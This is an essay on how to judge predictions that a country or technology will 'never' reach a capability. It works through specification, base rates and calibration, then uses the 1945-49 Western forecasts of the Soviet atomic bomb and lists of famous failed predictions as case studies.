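# Predictions that a country or technology will never reach a capability: their track record and its lessons for forecasters

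## What an impossibility claim says, and the ideas needed to judge it

An impossibility claim is a statement that a named country or technology will never reach a named capability. A capability is something the country or technology can demonstrably do. Engineers, intelligence analysts, investors and journalists make such claims, and people act on them. For example, a government that believes a rival will never build a certain weapon plans differently from one that expects the weapon in ten years. Some of these claims have failed within a few years and others have held, so anyone judging a new one has to estimate how likely it is to be true.

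Suppose a newspaper columnist writes that Varenia, an invented middle-income country of forty million people, "will never build its own jet engine". Five years later, a Varenian institute runs an engine on a test stand for nine minutes, using turbine blades bought abroad. Whether the columnist was wrong depends on the level of capability the columnist meant. The nine-minute run is a first demonstration. Regular production, with engines leaving a factory and going into aircraft, is much harder, and parity with the leader (an engine as efficient and durable as the best on the market) is harder still. The columnist also gave no date, no limit on cost and no rule about outside help. An engine that costs twenty times the market price would therefore still count against the claim, and so, arguably, would one that Varenia built from a licensed design, with hired foreign engineers or from stolen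 drawings.

Loose wording like this causes trouble even when people try to be careful. In 2016 two people bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, recounts that near the deadline nobody could say how to settle the bet. One candidate was a producer's test kitchen that at first gave its food away, so it was unclear whether it was a restaurant or "sold" anything. An arbiter had to rule, and was not certain of the ruling afterwards. Tight wording can also cause problems. Gil describes a betting contract on a North Korean missile launch whose rules named the US Department of Defense as the confirming source. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to confirm it, and the contract paid out as though there had been no launch.

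Much of the difficulty in judging a prediction comes from ambiguous verbs. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether the robotaxi company Waymo will "expand" to London, which could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger. These can be months apart, and in other cases the gap can be decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Both dates look late beside more recent forecasts. Part of the 69-year gap between them is real, since automating all labor requires companies to deploy the machines as well as someone to invent them. Phrasing also contributes, as the same paper reports that rewording a question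 while keeping its definition can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

Forecasters can make a vague claim testable by replacing the capability with a milestone, a dated and checkable event that shows someone has reached it. In *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock 2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran a large forecasting tournament for a US intelligence research agency, asks that questions pass a "clairvoyance test". A question passes if it will be settled within a fixed time and leave no room for debate about who was right. "Varenia will never build its own jet engine" fails this test, but "By the end of 2040 Europe's aviation regulator will certify for passenger service an engine that a Varenian company designed and assembled" comes much closer, though it still needs to specify what share of the parts may be foreign.

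### Three meanings of "never"

Even with the milestone fixed, the columnist could mean three different things:

- No one can do it, anywhere, by any means.
- Varenia cannot do it, or cannot do it by the method it has chosen.
- Varenia will not have done it by a given date.

If no one can build a machine, then Varenia cannot, and Varenia will not have one by 2040. People who argue for "never" often reason in the opposite direction, which is invalid. They point out that Varenia has no high-altitude test facility and only a few dozen specialists in turbine alloys. This is a good reason to doubt that Varenia will have a certified engine by 2035, a weak reason to think it can never make one, and no reason to think such an engine is impossible. With technologies, the mistake is usually to treat the limits of one method as proof that the goal is impossible. A proof that today's batteries are too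 heavy for long flights does not rule out electric flight by other means.

The word "cannot" makes it easy to confuse different kinds of impossibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten sentences that contain it, each true in its own way. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. One cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, because no one has built a plane that fast. A prisoner cannot leave the palace, because the doors are locked. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence clears him.

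The sentence about Fred is the kind to watch for in experts' statements. It describes what a particular person's evidence rules out, and different people have different evidence. A specialist who tells a reporter that Varenia "cannot" build the engine may mean only that they know of no way Varenia could do it. That is strong evidence if the specialist knows the Varenian program from the inside, but much weaker if the program is secret or the obstacle is an alloy that another laboratory is about to make.

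### Four grounds for saying it

The reasons people give for "never" fall mostly under four heads.

1. A law of nature forbids it, as the conservation of energy forbids a perpetual motion machine.
2. No one knows a method that would work.
3. The country or the developers have too little money, material, equipment or trained labor.
4. The people or its institutions supposedly have some defect that rules out success, for instance that its engineers can copy but not invent, or that its officials punish initiative.

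Only a hard limit, meaning a barrier set by a law of nature or a mathematical proof, can support the claim that no one will ever do something. Philosophers similarly distinguish what physics allows in theory from what is technologically possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* mentions this distinction among the several senses of physical possibility.

A missing method is a weaker ground for saying "never" than it sounds. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, because predicting a discovery in full would mean having already made it. If he is right, nobody can know that a method will stay missing, or that it will be found by a certain year. Outsiders can often count shortages, but budgets and workforces change, so shortages support claims with dates rather than claims of "never".

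An impossibility claim is hardest to test when it rests on a supposed defect in a country's people or institutions. Some institutions surely slow engineers down more than others. But people who argue from national character seldom say in advance what achievement would change their minds, and when the country achieves something, they can attribute it to copying.

### Ability and intention

A country may be able to build something and choose not to. Nuclear weapons are the standard case, and specialists call this nuclear latency. Pilat (2014), in *Report of a Workshop on Nuclear Latency*, defines it roughly as having many or all of the technologies, materials, skills and resources that a weapon requires, without having built a full operational weapon. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 countries that developed the capacity to build a nuclear bomb between 1939 and 2012, of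 which 10 went on to acquire an arsenal. A forecaster would have been right to say that the other 21 would not have the bomb by 2012, but wrong to say that they could not build it.

The count needs some caution, because outsiders can't easily see an ability that nobody uses. A few years before that dataset appeared, Sagan (2010) complained in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* that journalists, diplomats and scholars had exaggerated how many states could build a weapon quickly, and that even the best studies often relied on misleading measures. Some cases are still fairly clear. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as countries that could build a bomb quickly if they wished, and says few if any foreign observers think they are trying.

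It helps to write the two parts separately:

P(milestone) = P(serious attempt) × P(success, given a serious attempt)

Suppose there is a 25% chance that Varenia will make a serious attempt at the engine by 2040, and an 80% chance that such an attempt would succeed. The product is 20%. A neighboring country that is certain to try, but has only a 20% chance of succeeding, comes out at 20% as well. The two forecasts look identical and should respond to news very differently. If Varenia's parliament votes the money and the work begins in earnest, its figure jumps to 80%, while a similar vote next door changes nothing. (The formula leaves out success without a serious attempt, for example by buying a foreign firm that already makes the engine, which a careful milestone would either count or exclude.)

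### Base rates, calibration and two simple rules

The base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data* (Armstrong, 2001) gives the example of predicting whether a job applicant will stay more than a year, based on the last 50 people hired for that type of job. If 35 of them stayed that long, the base rate is 70%.

A reference class is the set of cases a forecaster treats as comparable, and the choice of class can change the forecast substantially. In an invented example, 20 countries have tried to build a jet engine and 8 had a certified one within 25 years, a base rate of 40%. Five of the 20 already made aircraft when they began, and 4 of those 5 succeeded, a base rate of 80%. If Varenia makes aircraft, it belongs to both classes, and no formula settles which one to use. The larger class has more cases, but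 the countries in the smaller one are more like Varenia. Choosing cases because of how they turned out is an error called selection bias.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 50 events, about 5 of them should happen. Saying "never" is a forecast of 0%, so a person who says it of 50 things is calibrated only if none of them ever happens. Tetlock considers forecasts of 0% and 100% generally unreasonable, and some scoring rules give them an infinite penalty when they turn out wrong.

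Calibration is only a minimum, though. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) points out that someone who always states the overall frequency of an event may be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding what to do in a particular case. Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, the skill of giving much higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. The paper also shows that several forecasts with little discrimination can combine into one with much more. Its example can be adapted to a 90-day season. One forecaster gives rain a chance of 1/3 on each of the first 60 days and 2/3 on each of the last 30. Another gives 2/3 on each of the first 30 days and 1/3 on each of the last 60. If both are calibrated, it rained on 20 of the first 30 days, but also on only 20 of the first 60. The middle 30 days must therefore have been dry, though both forecasters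 gave rain a 1/3 chance on each of them.

Two simple rules serve as benchmarks for more complex forecasting methods. One is the no-change forecast, which predicts that things will stay as they are. If Varenia's best engine produces 60 kilonewtons of thrust today, the forecast for 2035 is 60 kilonewtons. *Some simple forecasting methods*, a textbook chapter, calls rules of this sort surprisingly effective and uses them to judge other methods. They also do well on yes-or-no questions. Tetlock reports that in one year of his forecasting tournament, the status quo won out over change by about 70 to 30. But tournament questions have to close while the tournament is still running, and a longer period leaves more time for something to change. The no-change forecast is therefore weakest when it has no end date, as in a claim that a country will never reach a capability.

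Trend extrapolation forecasts by projecting a measured rate of change into the future. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places AI models on a common scale of capability, finds a gain of 0.55 units a year and projects about 1.65 units over three years. It calls this forecast naive because whatever drives the trend may weaken or strengthen. It also notes that a forecast made the same way in September 2024 would have been slightly too low. Sarma and colleagues object more generally that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau.

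Armstrong advises caution about trends when the situation is uncertain, and he considers it risky to extrapolate from fewer than about five observations. When a large structural change is likely, he ranks evidence from analogous cases above a series' own history. Many impossibility claims concern a change of this kind, in which a country or technology would do something for the first time, so there is reason to look at comparable cases before extrapolating from the data.

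### Why waiting can refute "never" but not confirm it

"Varenia will never build a jet engine" is a claim about every future year. A single engine would refute it, but even fifty years without one would not prove it, because Varenia could still build one later. Popper made this asymmetry the center of his philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that no amount of experience can verify a universal statement, while a single genuine counterexample falsifies it.

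An optimist who predicts that "Varenia will build a jet engine some day" can't be proved wrong, because the engine could always come later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes a similar point about the claim "unicorns exist", which nobody can definitively show to be false because failing to find a unicorn in one place does not prove that there are none elsewhere. Adding a deadline, such as the end of 2040, makes it possible to test both the optimist's prediction and the opposite prediction that Varenia will never build the engine, because on 1 January 2041 anyone can check whether it exists.

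Each year without success should slightly lower a forecaster's estimate of the chance that the capability will ever be reached, but never to zero. The size of the drop depends on how likely success had seemed in that year.

Popper accepted that observers make mistakes and that people may reasonably dispute whether a counterexample is genuine, so he demanded that the criteria of refutation "be laid down beforehand". Suppose Varenia's engine runs and the columnist replies that it depended on imported blades. That may be a fair point, and the columnist can make it testable by predicting that production will stop within a year of a ban on blade exports. But if the columnist says only that it was not really a Varenian engine, and would say so of any engine, then no engine could refute the claim.

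The asymmetry also distorts the record of such claims. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 20% chance to each of 100 questions of the form "will this happen by 2050?" By 2040, 15 of the events have happened and the other 85 questions are still open. Anyone who scores only the closed questions sees that all 15 events happened and concludes that the forecaster was far too skeptical. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates the effect by simulating 100,000 independent events and a forecaster who knows their exact probabilities. Even these forecasts look too low when checked at any time before the deadline. The distortion disappears once the deadline passes, but claims of "never" have no deadline, so they close only if they fail or someone proves a hard limit.

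### The order of work

The forecaster first states the claim as a milestone with a date, a level of capability and a rule about outside help, since every later number depends on these terms. The forecaster then finds comparable cases and their base rate before considering the arguments, because people who first hear a persuasive story about Varenia's metallurgists tend to settle on a number before they see the base rate. The next step is to test each reason for the "never" by asking whether it is a hard limit, a missing method, a shortage or a supposed national failing, and to check whether the country is trying to reach the milestone. Finally, the forecaster measures how far and how fast the work has moved, turns the result into probabilities for particular dates, and records them so they can be scored later.

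## Stating the claim exactly: forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States dropped two on Japan. In between, American and British officials, scientists and journalists made many forecasts of when this would happen, and nearly all their dates were too late. They had an easier task than most forecasters of technology because the bomb already existed, only one country was likely to build the next one soon, and several of the forecasters had helped to run the American program.

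Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects most of the forecasts below, and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) traces those made by the intelligence agencies. The last column converts each forecast to calendar years.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 Sept 1945 | Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project (the wartime bomb program) | 3 years for the science and 5 for the industry with a major effort; 7 to 10 at a peacetime pace | 1950 to 1955 |
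| 9 Oct 1945 | Groves, to the House | 5 to 20 years | 1950 to 1965 |
| 18 Oct 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| 25 Oct 1945 | President Harry Truman, reportedly | "never" | none |
| 29 Nov 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 years, if done in complete secrecy | 1960 to 1965 |
| 10 Dec 1945 | Arthur Vandenberg, senator | perhaps 2 years to "work out this atom science" | 1947 |
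| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years | 1951 |
| 31 Oct 1946 | US central intelligence | "stage of production" | 1950 to 1953 |
| 15 Dec 1947 | CIA | doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 | 1953 or later |
| April 1948 | Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory | not "for a long time to come" | none |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist and wartime laboratory director | at least 4 years; no surprise if not before 1970 | 1952 to 1970 |
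| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | by January 1951 | 1951 |
| July 1948 | CIA | mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probably | 1950 to 1953 |
| 24 Aug 1949 | CIA | the same, five days before the test | 1950 to 1953 |

### Truman's "never"

The only unqualified "never" in the table also has the weakest evidence behind it. Truman met Oppenheimer in the Oval Office on 25 October 1945. According to the usual story, Truman asked when the Russians would have a bomb, Oppenheimer said he did not know, and Truman answered, "Never." The historian Bill Black compared the accounts of the meeting in *Blood on Our Hands* (Contingent Magazine, 2023), and he takes this exchange from a 2005 biography of Oppenheimer.

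Truman did not record his conversations, and his appointment calendar lists only one other person in the room, the secretary of war. The two earliest accounts, both from 1946, are a memo Truman wrote and the diary of an official who heard him tell the story. The passages Black quotes from them concern Oppenheimer's remark about having blood on his hands and contain no forecast. Later tellers added a handkerchief offered in mockery and a witness who was almost certainly absent. The one-word reply attributed to the same meeting deserves some doubt too, but writers still repeat it as fact. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, does so without giving a source.

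Truman was more careful in public. At a press conference on 8 October, he dismissed the idea of sharing the engineering know-how with other countries, saying "I don't think they could do it, anyway" and explaining that they lacked the industrial plant (Truman Library, 1945). But when a reporter asked whether Russia might be able to use the know-how at some future time, he answered, "Your guess is as good as mine." His public claim was about a present shortage and left the future open. If he did say "never" to Oppenheimer 17 days later, he had dropped the qualification that made his public position defensible.

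### What "having the bomb" meant

Gordin argues that most of the forecasters were vague about what they were forecasting, which he calls the problem of specification. "Five years" could refer to any of several steps toward having a bomb. A country must work out the physics and find uranium ore. It must then either separate out a rare form of uranium or run ordinary uranium in a reactor, which turns some of it into plutonium. After that, it must design and test a bomb, build a stockpile, and have aircraft that can reach a target.

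Suppose someone predicted in October 1945 that the Soviets would have the bomb in five years, by October 1950. The accuracy of that forecast depends on whether "have the bomb" means having a reactor, a successful test or a stockpile. Lowenhaupt, who learned the date long afterwards, reports in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the first Soviet reactor started up on Christmas Day 1946, almost four years before the forecast date. The first test came 14 months before that date, but a stockpile came after it. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified records on the test, puts only a handful of deliverable weapons in Soviet hands at the end of 1951 and dates production in quantity from 1953.

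Some of the forecasts in the table look better when judged by exactly what they predicted. Vandenberg gave two years for the "atom science", and a working reactor came in about one, though two years seems reckless as a date for a weapon. The intelligence forecast of October 1946 put the "stage of production" between 1950 and 1953, which a lenient judge could call correct. The CIA's later reports can't be defended this way, because their forecasts were specifically about the first completed bomb.

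Groves attached a different condition to each of his three ranges. In September he separated a major effort from a peacetime one. In October he told the House that the answer depended on how "all-out" the effort was and how far the country disregarded security, and in November he gave the Senate a figure for a program run in complete secrecy. He is usually mocked because his longest estimate doubled within two months, but he had partly changed the question he was answering. The September minutes also do not make clear whether the five years for industry include the three for science. The date for a major effort is 1950 if they do and 1953 if they do not.

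Gordin also found that "five years" tended to move forward with the calendar. People who said it in 1945 said it again in 1947 and 1949, each time counting from the present. He notices the same number in the range the CIA gave in 1948, since mid-1950 was five years after the first American explosions and mid-1953 was five years after the report. Repetition made the figure look like a consensus, though the people giving it had different reasons and often meant different milestones. Giving a calendar date keeps the forecast from moving, because anyone who still says "1950" in 1949 has to defend it.

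### How the CIA arrived at mid-1953

The CIA's analysts had little direct evidence. Soviet physicists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly when the war began, the security police ran the atomic sites, and the agency had no agents in the country. According to Steury, the analysts relied instead on what they believed they could measure from outside.

The analysts began with uranium. Geological surveys from before the war showed little good ore in the Soviet Union. The best American ore was at least half uranium, while the Soviets often had to work with ore of 1 or 2 percent. In June 1947 the analysts estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, and assumed that this supply limited the whole program.

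The analysts based their timetable on the American one. They judged in the same month that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one that first ran in Chicago in December 1942. The Americans had needed two years and seven months to get from that reactor to their first test in July 1945. Adding the same interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb.

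Analysts then allowed for delays. Since April 1946 the United States and its allies had restricted exports of equipment that could help to produce uranium. In a March 1948 report, analysts assumed that these controls were working and that Soviet plants were short of laboratory equipment. Steury thinks this belief probably explains why the expected date of a Soviet bomb slipped to 1953. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that a bomb by mid-1950 was "remotely possible" and that mid-1953 was the most probable date. He acknowledged that the projection relied on American, British and Canadian experience.

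Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, complains that many such estimates contained no information from the Soviet Union at all, and Steury concludes that American experience did not offer a valid timetable. The dates suggest a narrower fault. The analysts started counting about six months late, treated the American pace as the worst case, and then added some three years for shortages. If they had instead added the American interval of two years and seven months to Christmas 1946, when the first Soviet reactor actually started, they would have reached late July 1949, about a month before the actual test. The close match is partly luck, since the Soviets had help that the Americans had lacked, as well as worse shortages, but the American interval was still a good enough guide.

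### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The analysts had one good source of evidence about the scale of the Soviet program. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day for shipment east. According to Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts on the case, they had confirmed by mid-January 1947 that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, so pure that the plant had to distill it.

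Calcium can strip uranium metal out of its compounds, but it must be very pure, because traces of elements such as boron absorb neutrons and stop a reactor. American firms made three to five tons of calcium a year for all non-atomic uses. German industry had used more during the war, mostly in alloys for railway bearings, but had not needed it distilled. In July 1947 a source inside the plant provided papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a German team that had made uranium for the Nazi program was working. An American laboratory tested samples and found the calcium pure enough for reactors.

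A ton of distilled calcium is enough to make a little over two tons of uranium metal. Calcium plants of the size the Soviets were planning could therefore support production of 50 to 60 tons of uranium a month, which would have used up all the uranium in the CIA's estimate in about four years. Either the Soviets were building far more capacity than they could use, or they had more ore than the analysts thought.

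The analysts chose the first explanation. In June 1947 they reported that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, objected that the known ore could not supply them, and concluded that the program was going badly. The calcium and ore evidence still conflicted in mid-1949. By then the Soviets had enough distilled calcium for 1,500 tons of uranium, but the ore estimate was 850 tons as probable and 1,320 as possible. The analysts resolved this by assuming one large reactor instead of two. In 1948 they had learned that Soviet reserves were larger than they had thought, but they raised only their forecast of the number of bombs and did not change the predicted dates. The Soviets had been mining usable ore in the Urals by 1946.

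Lowenhaupt calls his own side's attitude "hubris". Steury offers another explanation, that analysts trained in science trusted survey data over reports from informants. The analysts mistakenly treated the reserve figure as a measure of how much uranium existed. It counted only what people had found, and prospectors had hardly looked because uranium had few uses before the war apart from yellow pigment. A forecaster who meets a shortage argument can ask how hard anyone has looked for the resource, and whether they had any reason to look until now.

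Even if the low ceiling on ore had been right, it would have been a poor reason to expect the first Soviet bomb late, though a good reason to expect few bombs by 1955. By Lowenhaupt's numbers, two American-type reactors needed about 200 tons of uranium to start and 500 tons a year to run. One reactor would need half as much, and the oxide that the CIA believed the Soviets already held contained enough uranium for its first year.

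The calcium showed how much the Soviets were prepared to spend and build, but it gave a much fainter clue about timing. That clue came in February 1947, when the Soviets sent Bitterfeld a more realistic list of permitted impurities because they now had a working reactor to learn from. The analysts noticed the change but attributed it to tests on a small mock-up. They were also sorting through false leads, including several wrong destinations for the shipments and a magnesium process that they investigated at length but the Soviets never adopted.

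### Why the best-informed people gave the longest estimates

Gordin noticed that forecasters with more access to secrets tended to expect a longer wait. There are exceptions, such as Compton, whose minimum of four years matched the guess of William Laurence, a newspaper reporter. But Gordin has a good explanation for the overall pattern. Groves knew how much industry the bomb had required, and he was one of very few people who knew that a trust he had helped set up controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. Physicists had met their Soviet colleagues at conferences before the war and thought them as able as anyone at Los Alamos. Each group judged the whole task by the part it knew best, and the physicists' part was the one the Soviets could finish quickly.

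Groves had also asked industrialists. Houghton recounts a committee meeting on 1 June 1945 at which four company heads and senior managers gave their views of Soviet industry. The head of DuPont, which had built the American plutonium plant, thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build one like it if they had the basic plans. A Westinghouse executive estimated three years for a plant that separated uranium with magnets, and a Union Carbide executive estimated at least ten for one that forced gas through fine barriers. Groves came away more confident of a long delay, and in 1948 he told magazine readers that even a full set of blueprints would not have given the Soviets a bomb within a decade. But the Soviets needed only one route to a first bomb, and they took the plutonium route, for which the DuPont estimate implied 1949 or 1950 at the earliest.

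The longer estimates left out several things that were speeding up the Soviet work:

- Spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on American designs, which Burr says saved a year or two. Groves knew more about this spying than any other forecaster and seems not to have counted it. The CIA's analysts still denied in 1950 that it had helped.
- German specialists worked on uranium for the Soviets. Groves allowed for them in September 1945, but the CIA's analysts decided that the lack of good ore cancelled out their contribution. (Steury overstates how much they brought when he says the German program had been on the verge of a bomb. It had fallen just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to Lowenhaupt, in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*.)
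- Stalin could force the economy to serve the project. He took factories from Eastern Europe, sent prospectors across Central Asia and let a hungry population go without.
- Everyone now knew that a bomb would work. The Americans had spent two billion dollars without that assurance.

Groves deserves more credit than he usually gets. Gordin finds that the obstacles Groves named, chiefly scarce uranium and ruined heavy industry, were the ones that slowed the Soviets most. Groves also saw that the timing depended on how hard the government pushed. His first forecast allowed five years for a major effort, which was one of the better estimates if the five years ran from 1945. But he wrongly expected something closer to the peacetime pace.

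Historians disagree about how much the organization of intelligence mattered. Houghton blames the breakup of Groves's wartime intelligence service after 1945. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Book Review Roundtable*, reply that the Soviet Union was much harder to gather intelligence on than a defeated Germany, and that the government had shut out scientists who might have challenged its assumptions. The first reply is more convincing. According to Steury, the CIA analysts on the case were themselves nuclear physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project, and they still gave the ore survey more weight than the calcium evidence.

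### Rewriting the claim

Someone who heard "the Soviets will never get the bomb" in October 1945 could have asked the speaker to put a probability on each of these:

1. By the end of 1947, will a reactor on Soviet soil sustain a chain reaction?
2. By the end of 1950, will the Soviet Union set off a nuclear explosion, whatever help it has had from spies or foreign staff?
3. By the end of 1951, will it have at least 20 atomic bombs that its aircraft can carry?
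4. If its government orders an all-out effort before the end of 1945, will a nuclear explosion follow within five years of the order?

The answers turned out to be yes, yes, no and yes. If Groves had given the second question a low probability and the fourth a higher one, his listeners would have seen that he was unsure about Stalin's effort as well as about Soviet engineers.

Each question also needs a rule for settling it. Soviet statements were too unreliable to use, since the foreign minister hinted in 1947 that the bomb was no longer a secret, almost two years before the first Soviet test, and the government kept quiet about the test itself. The second question could be settled because an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September 1949 collected radioactive dust on its filters, and laboratories in the United States and Britain confirmed that the dust came from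 an atomic explosion. These detection flights had become routine only that spring. The first question would have stayed open for years, since outsiders had no way to see a reactor start.

The second question also uses the phrase "a nuclear explosion" so that a "device" that explodes counts, whether or not it is considered a bomb. Truman had announced the first Soviet explosion himself, but Time's *EX-PRESIDENTS* reported that days after he left office in January 1953, he told the reporter Robert Nixon he was "not convinced" the Russians had the bomb. In *Oral History Interview with Robert G. Nixon* (Hess, 1978), Nixon remembered Truman explaining that they had set off a "device", which was not the same as having a bomb. Congress's atomic energy committee replied that a board of leading physicists had unanimously found otherwise.

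The CIA's forecast specified a milestone and dates, but the agency's director could still defend it after it failed. In October 1949 Hillenkoetter told the same committee that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months", measuring from mid-1950. The chairman then read out the other date, mid-1953, which was almost four years off. The agency had called the first date "remotely possible" and the second "most probable", without giving a probability for either. If it had written down, say, a 5% chance of a test by mid-1950 and a 60% chance by mid-1953, the committee could have judged the forecast on both figures.

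## How often impossibility claims fail, and why lists of famous errors cannot tell us

The forecasts of the Soviet bomb are famous because most of them were wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often such forecasts fail. The same is true of magazine lists of bad predictions, in which eminent people dismiss the telephone, the computer and the iPhone. Someone who answers a claim of "never" with such a list is relying on predictions that were chosen because they failed.

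Suppose people make 1,000 predictions that something will never happen, and 100 of them fail. Writers remember 50 of the failures, since an expert who was confident and wrong makes a good story. They remember only 2 of the 900 predictions that held, because nothing happened. Anyone who studies only the 52 remembered predictions will find that 96% failed, although the true rate is 10%.

A longer list would not help. In this example, writers are 225 times as likely to remember a claim that failed (50 in 100) as one that held (2 in 900). With the same habits, failures would make up 69% of the remembered claims if only 1% of all claims failed, and 99.6% if half did. Failures would dominate the list at either rate, so finding that they dominate a real list is very weak evidence about the true rate.

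The bias in real life may be just as lopsided. A claim of "never" often holds because a project failed, and failed projects get little attention. *The Failure Gap* (Ritholtz, 2026) describes a scan of 2.4 million news articles that found failure under-reported in every domain. A single memorable case can also mislead. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass starvation, bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would cost more in ten years. All five became cheaper, so Ehrlich lost. But economists later checked every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 62% of the time, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (Epstein, 2019).

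Even the 10% in the example is incomplete, because a failure rate needs a time period. Suppose that each year 1% of the claims still standing fail. The same set of claims would then have a failure rate of about 10% after ten years, 39% after fifty and 63% after a hundred. In practice the yearly rate would probably decline, since claims that rest on a hard limit never fail and would make up a growing share of the survivors. A dismissal of the telephone from 1876 has had 150 years to fail, so it is a poor guide to whether a claim made last month will fail by 2035.

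### The stock quotations

Several of the best-known examples are probably not genuine. Charles Duell, the US patent commissioner, supposedly announced in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented, but nobody has traced the sentence to him, and his report for that year asked Congress to do more for inventors. Thomas Watson of IBM supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. There is no record of this, and it may be a garbled version of his son's remark to shareholders in 1953 that IBM had expected five orders for a new machine and got 18. Bill Gates supposedly said that 640 kilobytes of memory ought to be enough for anybody. *Use It Better*, Scientific American's collection of bad technology predictions, notes that there is no evidence Gates said this and that he denies it, but presents the Watson quote as real.

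Other quotations are genuine but are about demand. Ken Olsen, who ran the computer maker DEC, is often listed for a remark about home computers that *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* describes as doubt about the need for such machines. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft said in 2007 that the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share. Both men misjudged what customers would buy, but neither said the product could not be built. Home computers already existed, and Apple had already shown the phone in public.

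Scientific American's main list has seven quotations, at most two of which are about what a technology could do. A Western Union memo, which the magazine dates to 1876, said the telephone had too many shortcomings to be a serious means of communication. A US regulator said in 1961 that there was "practically no chance" of satellites improving telephone or television service inside the country. Of the other five, three are about demand and one predicts that the internet will collapse in 1996, which is a forecast that something will happen.

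The seventh comes from the article's own author, David Pogue, who wrote in 2006 that Apple would "probably never" make a phone. He reasoned that Steve Jobs would not let the phone companies control the design. He was right about Jobs, but Apple persuaded one company to give up that control in return for five years of exclusive sales. Pogue misjudged whether Apple would make a serious attempt, so his mistake is not evidence of how often people underestimate engineers.

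The same article also quotes Gates predicting in 2004 that spam would be solved within two years, and in 1987 that the operating system OS/2 would be perhaps the most important program of all time. One could easily fill a list with failed optimistic predictions like these and use it to argue that new technologies never arrive.

### "People always say that"

The analyst Benedict Evans objects to both kinds of list in *Not even wrong*. Critics called the airplane and the personal computer toys, but they said the same of many things that never became anything more. He concludes that neither "that doesn't work" nor "people always say that" helps predict whether a technology will succeed.

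Evans compares the Wright brothers' first airplane, which could fly about 200 metres, with the Bell Rocket Belt, which could keep a person in the air for 21 seconds. Both were expensive and useless at the time. Nothing prevented a better airplane, but the belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so a half-hour flight would have needed nearly two tonnes of fuel on the wearer's back. Evans says this isn't hindsight, because engineers knew it in 1962. He thinks anyone who predicts that a technology will or won't improve should explain what would have to change for it to get better.

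His argument about ridicule can be put in terms of probability. Suppose critics had dismissed nine out of ten of the inventions that later worked, and also nine out of ten of those that never did. Learning that critics dismissed an invention would then not change our estimate of its chances. If they had dismissed nine out of ten of the failures but only three out of ten of the successes, a dismissal would be evidence against an invention, and would cut its odds of success to a third of what they were.

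Evans seems to assume that the first case is the usual one. That may be right for casual mockery, but it is less likely for specialists, who ought to be better than chance at spotting ideas that won't work. Finding out requires a set of predictions chosen without looking at the outcomes.

### Reviews that begin with the forecasts

A few researchers have counted how many forecasts came true in a complete set of old technology forecasts. The best-known set is from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" through "Not Yet" to "What were they thinking?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was in or between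 the top two grades. About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate. The figure was about 80% in computers and communications and below about 50% in all other fields. The experts gave some of their highest ratings to the pervasive use of computers in business and some of their lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

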